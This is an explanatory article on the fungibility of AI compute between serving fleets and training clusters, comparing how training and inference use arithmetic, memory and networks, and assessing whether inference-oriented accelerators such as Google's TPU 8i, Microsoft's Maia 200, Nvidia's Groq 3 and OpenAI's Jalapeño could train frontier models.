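# Fungibility of AI compute between serving fleets and training clusters

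## What training and serving each ask of the hardware

Training and serving large AI models both take a lot of computing. Serving means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Both jobs run mainly on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Compute is fungible between the two jobs when a developer can move hardware from one to the other without losing too much speed or money.

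Suppose a lab has a large serving fleet (all the machines, often at many sites, that answer its users) and a smaller training cluster (machines on one fast network that can work on a single training run). Next month it wants to train a model several times too big for that cluster. The lab has more than enough chips in total, but using the serving fleet for training is difficult. The difficulty is partly commercial, because the serving machines earn revenue, and partly technical, because training and serving differ in arithmetic, memory, communication, and tolerance of delay and failure.

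### The two jobs

A language model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and serving leaves unchanged. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to make the correct token more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating those attempts means running the model as serving does, so pretraining differs from serving more than reinforcement learning does.

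Serving has two phases. In prefill, the machine reads the user's whole input in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that prefill resembles training because the chip's arithmetic speed usually sets the pace, while in decode the chip mostly waits on its memory. Some operators run the two phases on separate groups of machines, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes for the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

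The smallest useful group of GPUs is also much larger for training than for serving. According to Epoch AI, a research group, training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while running each copy of it takes a few dozen.

### Arithmetic

Two rules of thumb cover most of the counting. When a token passes through a model, each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2 operations per weight per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, explains why this triples the bill: the backward pass computes two sets of derivatives, and each costs about as much as the forward pass did. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) arrives at the same total. With N for the weights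 in use and D for the number of tokens:

- training takes about 6ND operations
- running the model takes about 2ND operations

Both rules leave out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. For training on short passages the omission is small. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute for DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion operations per token on passages of 4,096 tokens, where 6N gives 222 billion. For very long inputs the omission is serious, and 2ND gives only a lower bound. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes a test at 128,000 tokens in which doubling one part of the attention mechanism raised the arithmetic of inference by 83%.

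Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for any one token. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used, takes 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Serving it takes 64 billion operations per token, so the training run takes as many operations as serving 45 trillion tokens.

That is less than it sounds, because Alibaba's serving engine processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day, according to *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The comparison is loose, since those tokens are spread across about 100 models, some perhaps much smaller than Kimi K2, and the engine reuses stored results for repeated input. A run of this size also doesn't need a giant cluster. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar model from a South Korean government project, with 33 billion weights in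 use per token, which its developers planned to train in about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Completing 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations on that schedule would require each GPU to sustain about 0.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Raw operations are therefore the part of a training run that a big serving fleet can most easily supply.

The catch is how much of a chip's arithmetic a job can use, its utilisation. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the simplest case, a model on a single chip. To produce one more token for each of b users, the chip must read all N weights from memory once and do 2Nb operations. If each weight takes p bytes, the memory delivers B bytes a second and the chip does C operations a second, the step lasts as long as the slower of the two:

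time per step = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

The two terms are equal when b = pC / 2B. For an Nvidia H100, with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second and 16-bit weights, b is about 300 users at once. With fewer users, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for weights to be read from memory. A sparse model such as Kimi K2 needs far more users at once, because each token uses only a small part of the weights and so fewer users share each read.

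Training and prefill avoid this problem because they process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) therefore classes GPUs as well suited to both. It describes their arithmetic units as often idle during long decodes, though still drawing power. A buyer who cares only about decode would rather pay for memory speed than for arithmetic, and some accelerators are designed that way. A fleet of these accelerators has less arithmetic capacity for training than its price or power bill would suggest.

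### Memory

Serving needs the weights. Training needs the weights plus several other numbers for each one. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, gives the standard account for mixed-precision training, in which the chip does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and keeps more precise copies for the updates. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same figures. For each weight, the machines hold:

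- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction and size of the correction that the latest batch suggests
- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the usual optimiser, Adam, consults when it decides how far to move the weight

The full training state takes 16 bytes per weight. ZeRO gives the example of GPT-2, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The weights alone take up 3 gigabytes, but the full training state takes up 24. Training also needs working space, so the model would not train on a 32-gigabyte GPU using the standard software of the time.

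For a model with 1 trillion weights, the training state is about 16 terabytes. Serving the same model takes 1 terabyte if the developer compresses each weight to 8 bits, or 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits, so training takes 16 to 32 times as much memory as one serving copy. Moonshot used 4 bits for a later version of its model, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models*.

The 16-byte figure depends on the training recipe. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a different optimiser, Muon, which keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. Moonshot reports that the 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients took up about 6 terabytes, spread over a group of 256 GPUs. The optimiser's own data needed additional memory, and when the cluster was small, Moonshot could move some of that data to the ordinary memory of the host computers.

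Both jobs also need working memory. Training has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Moonshot had too little room for these even after spreading everything else out, so it recomputed some, compressed others and moved the rest off the GPUs. Serving has to keep a record of each conversation so far, called the key-value (KV) cache. In DeepSeek-V3 the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. At that rate, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes, and a hundred such conversations need 700 gigabytes, more than the compressed weights of the trillion-weight model. But each user's cache is separate, so an operator can put the next conversation on another machine.

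In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, memory depends on the total number of weights, while arithmetic depends only on those in use. Most of Kimi K2's weights sit in 384 blocks per layer, called experts, and a small router sends each token to 8 of them. Only the chosen experts do any multiplying for that token. The next token may go to a different 8, and a sizable batch will use nearly all of them, so every expert has to be in memory. Training also requires memory for each expert's gradient and running averages. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. With 1 trillion weights, it would have the same 16 terabytes of training state, but training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, about 31 times as many as Kimi K2.

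The same rules, applied to some published models, give the following estimates.

| Model | Total weights | Weights in use per token | Training state at 16 bytes per weight | Weights at 4 bits | Operations per training token (6N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 6.5 TB | 0.2 TB | 2,430 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 10.7 TB | 0.34 TB | 222 billion |
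| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 11 TB | 0.34 TB | 198 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 16.6 TB | 0.52 TB | 192 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 45 TB | 1.4 TB | 624 billion |

Llama, the oldest of the five, needs the least memory and by far the most arithmetic. The move to sparse models has reduced the arithmetic needed for training, but training still needs a lot of memory. A run that needs more memory has to span more chips, whether or not it needs their arithmetic.

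One chip could once hold a model, but a single serving copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 now runs on a small cluster. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion weights in use, and Kimi (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators joined by very fast links. The compressed weights would fit on far fewer, but the model runs more efficiently when more chips share such links.

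### Communication

A serving fleet consists of many such copies, or replicas, each of which has a full set of weights and handles its own requests. In Erdil's model, once a replica has enough requests to keep its chips busy, it is better to send further requests to another replica than to enlarge the batch. Alibaba's deployment spans several clusters and sites, and a central component assigns each request to a machine based on the machine's load and whether it already has stored results for the same opening text. Replicas need to exchange little data, and ordinary data-centre links can carry it.

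The chips within a replica exchange heavy traffic because they have to combine their work on every token. Ma and Patterson note that the messages in decode are small and frequent, so network latency matters more than bandwidth. Designers of training networks have mostly prioritized bandwidth.

In pretraining, all the machines work on one set of weights. Each group of machines processes its share of a batch and computes its own gradients. The groups then combine their gradients and update the weights before starting the next batch. Moonshot used batches of 67 million tokens, so over 15.5 trillion tokens the cluster repeated this cycle about 230,000 times. In each cycle, a machine on a slow link can hold up all the others. A lab that wants to use serving replicas in a training run therefore has to check how they are connected to each other, which mattered little while they were serving.

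### Delay and failure

Serving places stricter demands on response time than training does, because users expect an answer within seconds, while training takes weeks and nobody is waiting for any particular step. Requests that customers submit in bulk and collect later are an exception.

The reverse is true of failures. When a serving machine breaks down, the others take over its traffic and rerun the interrupted requests, as Cao, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *LUMEN*, though some users wait longer. One failed node makes the rest of its replica useless until the operator restarts the node and reloads the weights, according to *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026), but other replicas keep running.

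A conventional training run stops entirely when any part of it fails. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. Their remedy divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs and restarts only the group with the fault while the others keep training. This raised the useful share to 80%. The groups are somewhat independent, like serving replicas, but they still have to exchange gradients at every step.

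Slow machines also do harm, and they are harder to spot because they may report no error. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of pretraining on 504 GPUs, cites a study of larger clusters in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow machines, and those jobs took about a third longer on average. A slow machine in a serving fleet mostly delays its own users, but in a synchronous training run it holds up every other machine. A lab that converted part of its serving fleet to training would therefore have to remove slow machines it could previously tolerate.

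### Degrees and direction of fungibility

Whether serving hardware can train is therefore a matter of degree. A chip may be able to do the arithmetic and hold its share of the training state but lack a fast enough network to its neighbours. The network may be adequate within each site, but no single site may have enough chips. Power can also be a problem. Lockwood quotes measurements in which training changed a cluster's power draw by up to 37.5% of its provisioned capacity within two seconds, compared with at most 9% for inference. At a 50-megawatt site, those changes would be nearly 19 megawatts and less than 5. Even hardware that meets all the physical requirements may not help at short notice if the lab cannot move users off it and start a training job in time.

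In an interview with Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Microsoft's chief executive said he wants "fungibility of the fleet" across every stage from training to inference. He attributes much of that fungibility to software that can evict one workload and schedule another.

The direction of conversion also matters. Kimi K2's training setup works in blocks of 32 machines with 8 GPUs each, or 256 GPUs. Each GPU is an Nvidia H800 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a block has about 20 terabytes, enough for the 16 terabytes of standard training state and some working space. A lab could convert the block to serving by splitting it into 16 pairs of machines. Each pair would have 1.28 terabytes, enough for a full copy of the model at 8 bits and a modest KV cache. The fast network between pairs would go largely unused.

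If a lab buys 16 such pairs for serving and installs them in different cities, it has the same GPUs and the same 20 terabytes of memory in total. But no pair can hold even the 16-bit weights, which need about 2 terabytes, and the pairs can pool their memory only over long-distance links. Using a training cluster for serving leaves some expensive equipment unused, while using a serving fleet for training requires adding equipment it never had. This fits the history of the hardware. Ma and Patterson observe that inference systems have usually been cut-down versions of training systems, with fewer or smaller chips.

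A training cluster can still be in the wrong place for serving users. Fairwater 2, the Atlanta data centre where Patel interviewed Nadella, has a network designed to join several sites in one training job, and Nadella expects to use it for inference as well. He also warned against concentrating capacity at sites that suit training but may be poor for serving. Distance matters less as AI systems take on tasks lasting hours, because a network delay of a fraction of a second adds little to the total time. However, Nadella said European data rules can prevent Microsoft from sending a request to Texas and back, even when the user would accept the delay.

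## Accelerators built for inference and whether they can train frontier models

When a lab serves users on the same GPUs it trains on, the chip itself is no obstacle to switching between the two uses, but an inference-specialised accelerator, designed mainly or only to run finished models, may be. Product names don't reliably indicate which chips are specialised for inference. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips to both train and serve its Claude models, while Meta's "Training and Inference Accelerator" family includes two chips that Meta optimised for inference first.

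### What a designer gives up

Circuits that multiply numbers with fewer bits take less space and energy. A designer who expects a chip to run only trained models can fill it with 4-bit and 8-bit multipliers and leave little room for 16-bit ones. A 4-bit floating-point number (FP4) has eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. To cover a wider range, chips apply a shared scale factor to each small block of numbers, which contains 32 numbers in the MXFP4 format.

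Serving works well with numbers this coarse because the weights no longer change and the developer can test the rounded model before releasing it. In training, though, one update moves a weight by far less than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit numbers, so the machines have to keep a more precise master copy of the weights. Inference chips can usually update this copy in 32 bits on their vector units (circuits that work through lists of numbers), because the update takes only a few operations per weight. Gradients are harder to handle. They vary enormously in size, and the small ones round to zero in a block with one scale factor. They also go through the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the backward pass, which the vector units are usually too slow to do.

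Those multiplications need less precision than they used to. DeepSeek trained V3 with most of its matrix arithmetic in 8 bits. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of that arithmetic in 4 bits, though they kept some layers at 16 bits and needed special rounding methods. So a chip with fast 4-bit and slow 16-bit arithmetic can train slowly with a standard recipe or faster with a riskier one. A chip with no floating-point arithmetic can't train a large model in any usual way. One such chip was Google's first TPU, an inference card that multiplied integers.

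Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Designers optimizing for decode add HBM bandwidth relative to arithmetic, which makes the chip more expensive but doesn't hurt training, though training leaves some of the bandwidth unused. Replacing HBM with SRAM, memory on the processor itself, does hurt training. SRAM is much faster, but it takes up so much space that an ordinary-sized chip holds only hundreds of megabytes. At 16 bytes per weight, the training state then has to be spread over hundreds of times as many chips. It would still fit, but that many chips would cost too much unless the designer adds a large store of memory outside the chip.

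Frontier training connects tens of thousands of chips, so the links between chips limit the size of a run. A chip with few network ports can still take part in a small run, but a software update can't add the ports it would need for a larger one.

Missing software for the backward pass is the easiest omission to fix, but fixing it still takes time. Training needs a derivative for every operation in the model, routines that add up gradients across chips, an optimiser, and a way to save and restore the whole training state. A company that builds a chip for serving may write none of these, and until somebody does, the chip can't train models even if its hardware is capable of it. The software is also hard to test. A team can check a serving routine by comparing the model's answers with those from a GPU, but a slight bias in a gradient routine may show up only after thousands of training steps.

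### General accelerators

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the standard example of hardware that handles both training and inference. The latest generation, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and reads it at 22 terabytes a second, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. The previous generation, Blackwell, trains and serves models such as A.X K2.

Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) argues that mainstream GPUs are built for large-scale pretraining, the most demanding job, and are less cost-effective for serving. But GPU design has also moved towards inference. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists Blackwell Ultra at 15 petaflops (15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in FP4, a 4-bit format that few training runs use. Its 8-bit figure of 10 petaflops relies on sparsity, which skips half the multiplications and is seldom used in training. Without sparsity,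 the 8-bit speed is 5 petaflops, a third of the FP4 speed.

Amazon's Trainium3, by contrast, is rated at 2.5 petaflops in both FP4 and 8-bit arithmetic, and at 0.67 in the 16-bit format BF16, according to Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026). Using 4-bit numbers on this chip saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, so switching from 4-bit serving to 8-bit training wouldn't reduce its rated speed.

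### Chips tilted towards inference

Google designed separate chips for training and inference in its eighth TPU generation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8t as a chip for large-scale pretraining and the TPU 8i as one for serving and for sampling, the generation of text during reinforcement learning. The 8i has a third more HBM than the 8t (288 gigabytes against 216), about a third more bandwidth and three times the SRAM, but 80% of the FP4 arithmetic throughput. Google engineers explained at Hot Chips in August 2026 that inference needs more HBM per unit of compute, while training needs more arithmetic and connectivity (ServeTheHome, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

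By the formula in the previous section, an 8t serving a simple dense model with 4-bit weights needs about 480 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The 8i has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, so it needs only about 290. Training processes far more tokens at once than either figure, so arithmetic is the bottleneck on both chips. An 8i can therefore do roughly four-fifths of the training work of an 8t, and it leaves some of its memory bandwidth unused.

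The 8t and 8i differ more in their networks than in their chips. Up to 9,600 8t chips form a "superpod", a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connects to its neighbours and the edges wrap around. Another network, Virgo, links over 134,000 chips. The grid suits dense training, where traffic runs mostly between neighbours, but a message crossing an 8 by 8 by 16 grid of 1,024 chips may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Google gave the 8i a different layout, Boardfly, which cuts the maximum to 7 hops, because chips serving a mixture-of-experts model send small, urgent messages to arbitrary other chips. A Boardfly pod has up to 1,152 chips, of which 1,024 are active.

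An 8i pod has about 295 terabytes of HBM, several times the 45 terabytes of training state for a model the size of Kimi K3, so it could train a large model. But matching the arithmetic throughput of one 8t superpod would take about 12 of these pods, and they would have to exchange gradients over slower links.

Google's statements support this. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads", and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends the 8i for inference and reinforcement learning. Google has since added two more versions. The 8i Max doubles the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of the 8i. The 8tx is mainly for confidential inference, though Google says it is also for small-scale training. In November 2026 Google still listed all four eighth-generation chips as coming soon. Its previous chip, Ironwood, is generally available for both training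 and inference.

Microsoft describes Maia 200 as an accelerator built for inference, with 216 gigabytes of HBM at 7 terabytes a second and a network of up to 6,144 chips. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, its matrix unit handles 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit numbers, while its vector unit does the 16-bit and 32-bit work. This makes BF16 about eight times slower than FP4. Signal65 lists 10.1 petaflops in FP4, 5.1 in 8-bit and 1.27 in BF16. That BF16 figure is still higher than the H100's, and labs trained many frontier models on H100s. On rated speed alone, Maia 200 is a mediocre training chip for its generation, but a usable one. Microsoft plans to use it for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and hasn't described a pretraining run on it.

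Meta says it wants its MTIA chips to handle both training and serving. The MTIA 300 is already in production, training the models that rank posts and videos, and Meta (2026) credits network chiplets inside the package for its performance. Ranking models are not language models, but the chip does run a backward pass and exchange gradients. Later MTIA chips are designed more for serving. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* lists 9.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for the MTIA 400 and twice that for the MTIA 450. The 450 also runs six times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Meta says the 450 and its successor, the 500, can train generative models as needed, but this is still a plan because neither chip reaches mass deployment until 2027.

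Nvidia's H20 is better suited to inference than training because Nvidia made it by cutting down the H100 to meet American export rules, for sale in China. The H20 kept the fast links between GPUs and got more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and more bandwidth (4 terabytes a second against 3.35), but its BF16 speed fell from about 0.99 petaflops to 0.15. It therefore decodes well but trains at about 15% of the H100's speed, with the same software. A.X K2's developers planned their 70-day run on 512 B200s. Matching those would take about 7,800 H20s at the same utilisation. Hardware like this can certainly train, but a buyer would need about 15 times as many chips as with B200s, and the power, space and network to run them.

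### Chips for one phase of inference

Groq's design looks the least suitable for training. Nvidia acquired the chip company's technology and now sells a Groq 3 chip with no HBM. The chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* gives its speed as 1.2 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. By the same formula, just four simultaneous users keep its arithmetic units fully busy. That makes it very good at producing tokens quickly for a few people, and Nvidia sells it in racks of 256 to work beside Rubin GPUs.

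A rack of Groq chips holds 128 gigabytes. The 4-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill four racks, and its standard training state of 16 terabytes would fill 125 racks, or 32,000 chips, not counting working space. The same state would fit in 56 Rubin GPUs. Training on Groq chips is conceivable, but nobody with access to GPUs would have a reason to do it. According to CRN, Nvidia's Ian Buck describes the chips as strictly for very fast token generation.

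Nvidia designed Rubin CPX for prefill rather than decode. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* explains that the chip favours arithmetic over memory speed and uses GDDR, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. Prefill resembles training, so a prefill chip keeps much of what training needs, but how far a lab could have used CPX for training would have depended on its links to other chips. CPX may never ship. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia's representatives "more or less discounted" it when reporters asked about it in 2026, although Nvidia hasn't formally cancelled it.

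Cerebras's processors rely on SRAM but can still train models, although labs now mostly value them for fast serving. The current processor takes up an entire silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about 90 times as much as a Groq chip. For training, Cerebras keeps the weights and optimiser state in a separate memory unit, which streams the model to the wafer one layer at a time and receives the gradients back. In 2023 the company released Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models with up to 13 billion parameters, which it had trained on 16 machines of the previous generation. This is far from frontier training, as the largest model took about 2 × 10²² operations, under 1% of what Kimi K2 took.

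### Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the most important case because OpenAI trains frontier models and plans to install the chip in very large numbers. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June 2026 with Broadcom, which turned the design into a manufacturable chip. The announcement presents it as a new design for language-model inference, "not a general-purpose accelerator adapted from earlier AI workloads". OpenAI published measurements and gave a technical talk at Hot Chips in August.

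The chip is built around a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which the weights stay in place while the inputs flow past them. For this reason, TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places it in the same broad family as Google's TPU. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip has 64 core slices, each with its own slice of HBM. A core can read its own slice with little delay, which helps most when the software places each part of the weights and KV cache next to the core that will use it. A separate on-chip network combines results from different cores.

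ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists Jalapeño's main specifications as 216 gibibytes (232 gigabytes) of HBM4, 15.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 13.4 petaflops in MXFP4, within a 700-watt package. In the 8-bit version of the format, the speed drops to 3.4 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware. Halving the precision usually doubles a chip's speed, but here it quadruples it, which suggests OpenAI strongly favoured 4-bit work. The chip also has very high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. By the formula used for Google's chips, it needs only about 220 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

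Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) examined the chip in OpenAI's laboratory and describe its network in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. A rack has 128 chips, and each can send 600 gigabytes a second to the others. Sixteen racks form a group of 2,048 chips, across which each chip can send another 200 gigabytes a second. Serving today's models requires much less than this, but Shan and colleagues explain that the networking is only about 10% of the system's cost and leaves room for models of 10 to 20 trillion parameters. The only route they describe beyond the group is the ordinary data-centre link on each host computer, which carries 50 gigabytes a second for eight chips. Each chip therefore gets about 6 gigabytes a second, roughly a thirtieth of the 200 it can send across the group.

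*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the chip "fungible" in a narrower sense than the one used here, meaning that it can move between prefill and decode. An operator with separate chips for each phase has to guess the right mix, and when traffic changes, some chips sit idle while still drawing power. OpenAI preferred one chip that does both phases well and switches off whichever circuits the current phase doesn't need. The same reasoning could support a single chip for training and serving, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that frontier training and high-volume inference have different requirements for chips, networks and power.

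In OpenAI's tests on three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Shan and colleagues, who watched the tests, caution that OpenAI supplied the numbers, that the requests were simpler than those of real AI agents, and that Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. They found that Jalapeño and Rubin had almost the same output per dollar, though Jalapeño wasn't yet using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

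The chip will matter for capacity mainly from 2027. OpenAI planned a limited number of systems by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise through 2027, with most of the output late in the year, and say the next goal is 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 chips and its companion rack of host computers draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips, leaving cooling aside. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to deploy at gigawatt scale, which would mean up to 800,000 chips.

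### Whether Jalapeño could train

Several outlets say that Jalapeño isn't for training. Axios, in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), reports that the chip "isn't designed for training new models". TechInsights calls it "inference only", and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*, contrasts it with Rubin, which can do both. OpenAI is less definite in its own two announcements. It describes a chip for inference and says it will keep deploying chips from Nvidia and other partners for both training and inference. It doesn't say whether Jalapeño can run a backward pass, and a chip not designed for training may still be able to do some.

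Based on the published figures, neither arithmetic speed nor memory would prevent these chips from training a frontier model. A group of 2,048 chips can perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it would complete the 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations of a training run the size of Kimi K2's in about 12 days. Its 475 terabytes of memory are nearly 30 times the size of the training state. The network within the group is also faster per chip than the links between servers in many clusters that have trained large models. However, a frontier run would need many such groups, and the slow links between them could become a serious constraint.

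It is less certain whether Jalapeño's arithmetic is precise enough for training. The chip supports an 8-bit format, and DeepSeek has shown that 8-bit training works at scale. Tom's Hardware remarks that the chip's other format, MXFP4, may not be enough for training, which is fair for a standard recipe. DeepSeek's engineers also found that 8-bit training depends on how precisely a chip adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, and complained that Nvidia's Hopper GPUs did this too coarsely. OpenAI hasn't published how precisely Jalapeño does it. The chip also has vector cores that handle 32-bit numbers, which can be used to update the master weights. Shan and colleagues saw it run a fluid simulation in 32-bit arithmetic and the video game Doom, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of inference operations.

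The remaining question is software, where the evidence is mixed. Engineers write Jalapeño's routines almost at the level of machine instructions, and some are about 3,000 lines long. Training would require a backward-pass counterpart for every routine, which in the past might have taken a large team years to write. But OpenAI's coding system, Codex, wrote the routines for DeepSeek's unusual attention mechanism without help from OpenAI's specialists. Within two months, a team using Codex had three open-weight models running well, none of which had been in OpenAI's original plans for the chip. OpenAI could probably have a working version of training software for Jalapeño in months if it wanted one.

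Jalapeño could probably train models with some loss of speed and extra engineering work, but OpenAI has probably had no reason to make it do so while it can buy GPUs. It counts as inference-only for a run that has to start within days or weeks, but may not for one that is a year or more away.

### The chips compared

All speeds in the table are peak rates in petaflops, without sparsity. The last column gives what is publicly known about training on each chip or its close relatives.

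| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Number formats and speed | Chips on one fast network | Documented training use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 | FP4: 35 | 72 per rack | Earlier Nvidia GPUs trained Kimi K2 and many others |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 | FP4 and FP8: 2.5; BF16: 0.67 | 144 | Claude models, on earlier Trainium chips |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 | FP4: 12.6 | 9,600 | Designed for pretraining |
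| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 | FP4: 10.1 | 1,152 | Google recommends it for reinforcement learning |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 7 | FP4: 10.1; FP8: 5.1; BF16: 1.27 | 6,144 | Reinforcement learning planned |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 288 GB | 9.2 | MX4, MX8, FP8 | 72 per rack | Recommendation models, on the MTIA 300 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4 | FP8: 0.3; BF16: 0.15 | 8 per server | Same training software as the H100 |
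| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM, plus external memory | 21,000 | 16-bit | One wafer per machine | Models up to 13 billion parameters, on the previous generation |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 232 GB | 15.4 | MXFP4: 13.4; MXFP8: 3.4 | 2,048 | OpenAI describes only inference |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | FP8: 1.2 | 256 per rack | Nvidia describes only inference |

### How inference-only chips free GPUs for training

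A chip that is never used for training can increase a lab's training capacity by taking over serving work from GPUs. This may matter more than whether Jalapeño can train models.

Suppose a lab serves its users on 150 megawatts of GB300 machines. At 1.5 times the work per watt, the lower end of OpenAI's results, 100 megawatts of Jalapeño machines would do the same job. If the lab has 100 megawatts of new power, it can add the Jalapeño machines and use all 150 megawatts of GPUs for training. If it has no new power, it can keep only 50 megawatts of the GPUs running alongside the new chips. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is limited by power rather than money or floor space, so the second case is closer to its situation. The 1.5 figure is based on the chips' power ratings and one kind of request, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

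Several things would reduce the effect. TechInsights expects OpenAI to leave many existing models where they are, because business customers build products around a particular model and want it to stay available. New and heavily used models would move first. The freed GPUs would also still be in buildings that the lab chose for serving, with whatever network it installed there. Finally, Friar expects cheaper AI to lead to more use, in which case the lab may use the freed GPUs to serve new customers.

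The comparison also depends on what the lab would otherwise have bought. A lab gains training capacity if it buys Jalapeño in addition to its planned GPUs, but if it buys Jalapeño instead of GPUs, it may end up with fewer chips that can train than it would have had, although it serves its users more cheaply.

Displacement also changes the latent reserve, the serving capacity that a lab could divert to a training run at short notice. Before displacement, the lab in the example could train on its 150 megawatts of serving GPUs only by cutting off its users. Afterwards, those GPUs can train all year without users noticing, but the fleet that replaced them could add little to a training run in an emergency. A lab that displaces all its serving GPUs therefore has more training capacity day to day but almost no reserve.

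### How much new capacity is inference-only

Companies rarely publish how many of each chip they install, so any figure is a rough estimate. The estimates here assume that the world adds about 15 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 and 25 in 2027, either of which could be wrong by half. In 2026, Jalapeño contributes well under 100 megawatts and Nvidia's Groq racks are new, so together they might come to between 100 and 400 megawatts, or roughly 1 to 3% of the total. In 2027, the two could plausibly come to 0.5 to 3 gigawatts, or 2 to 12%, and about 5% seems the best single guess. Their share of total arithmetic capacity would be smaller, because each Groq chip has so little.

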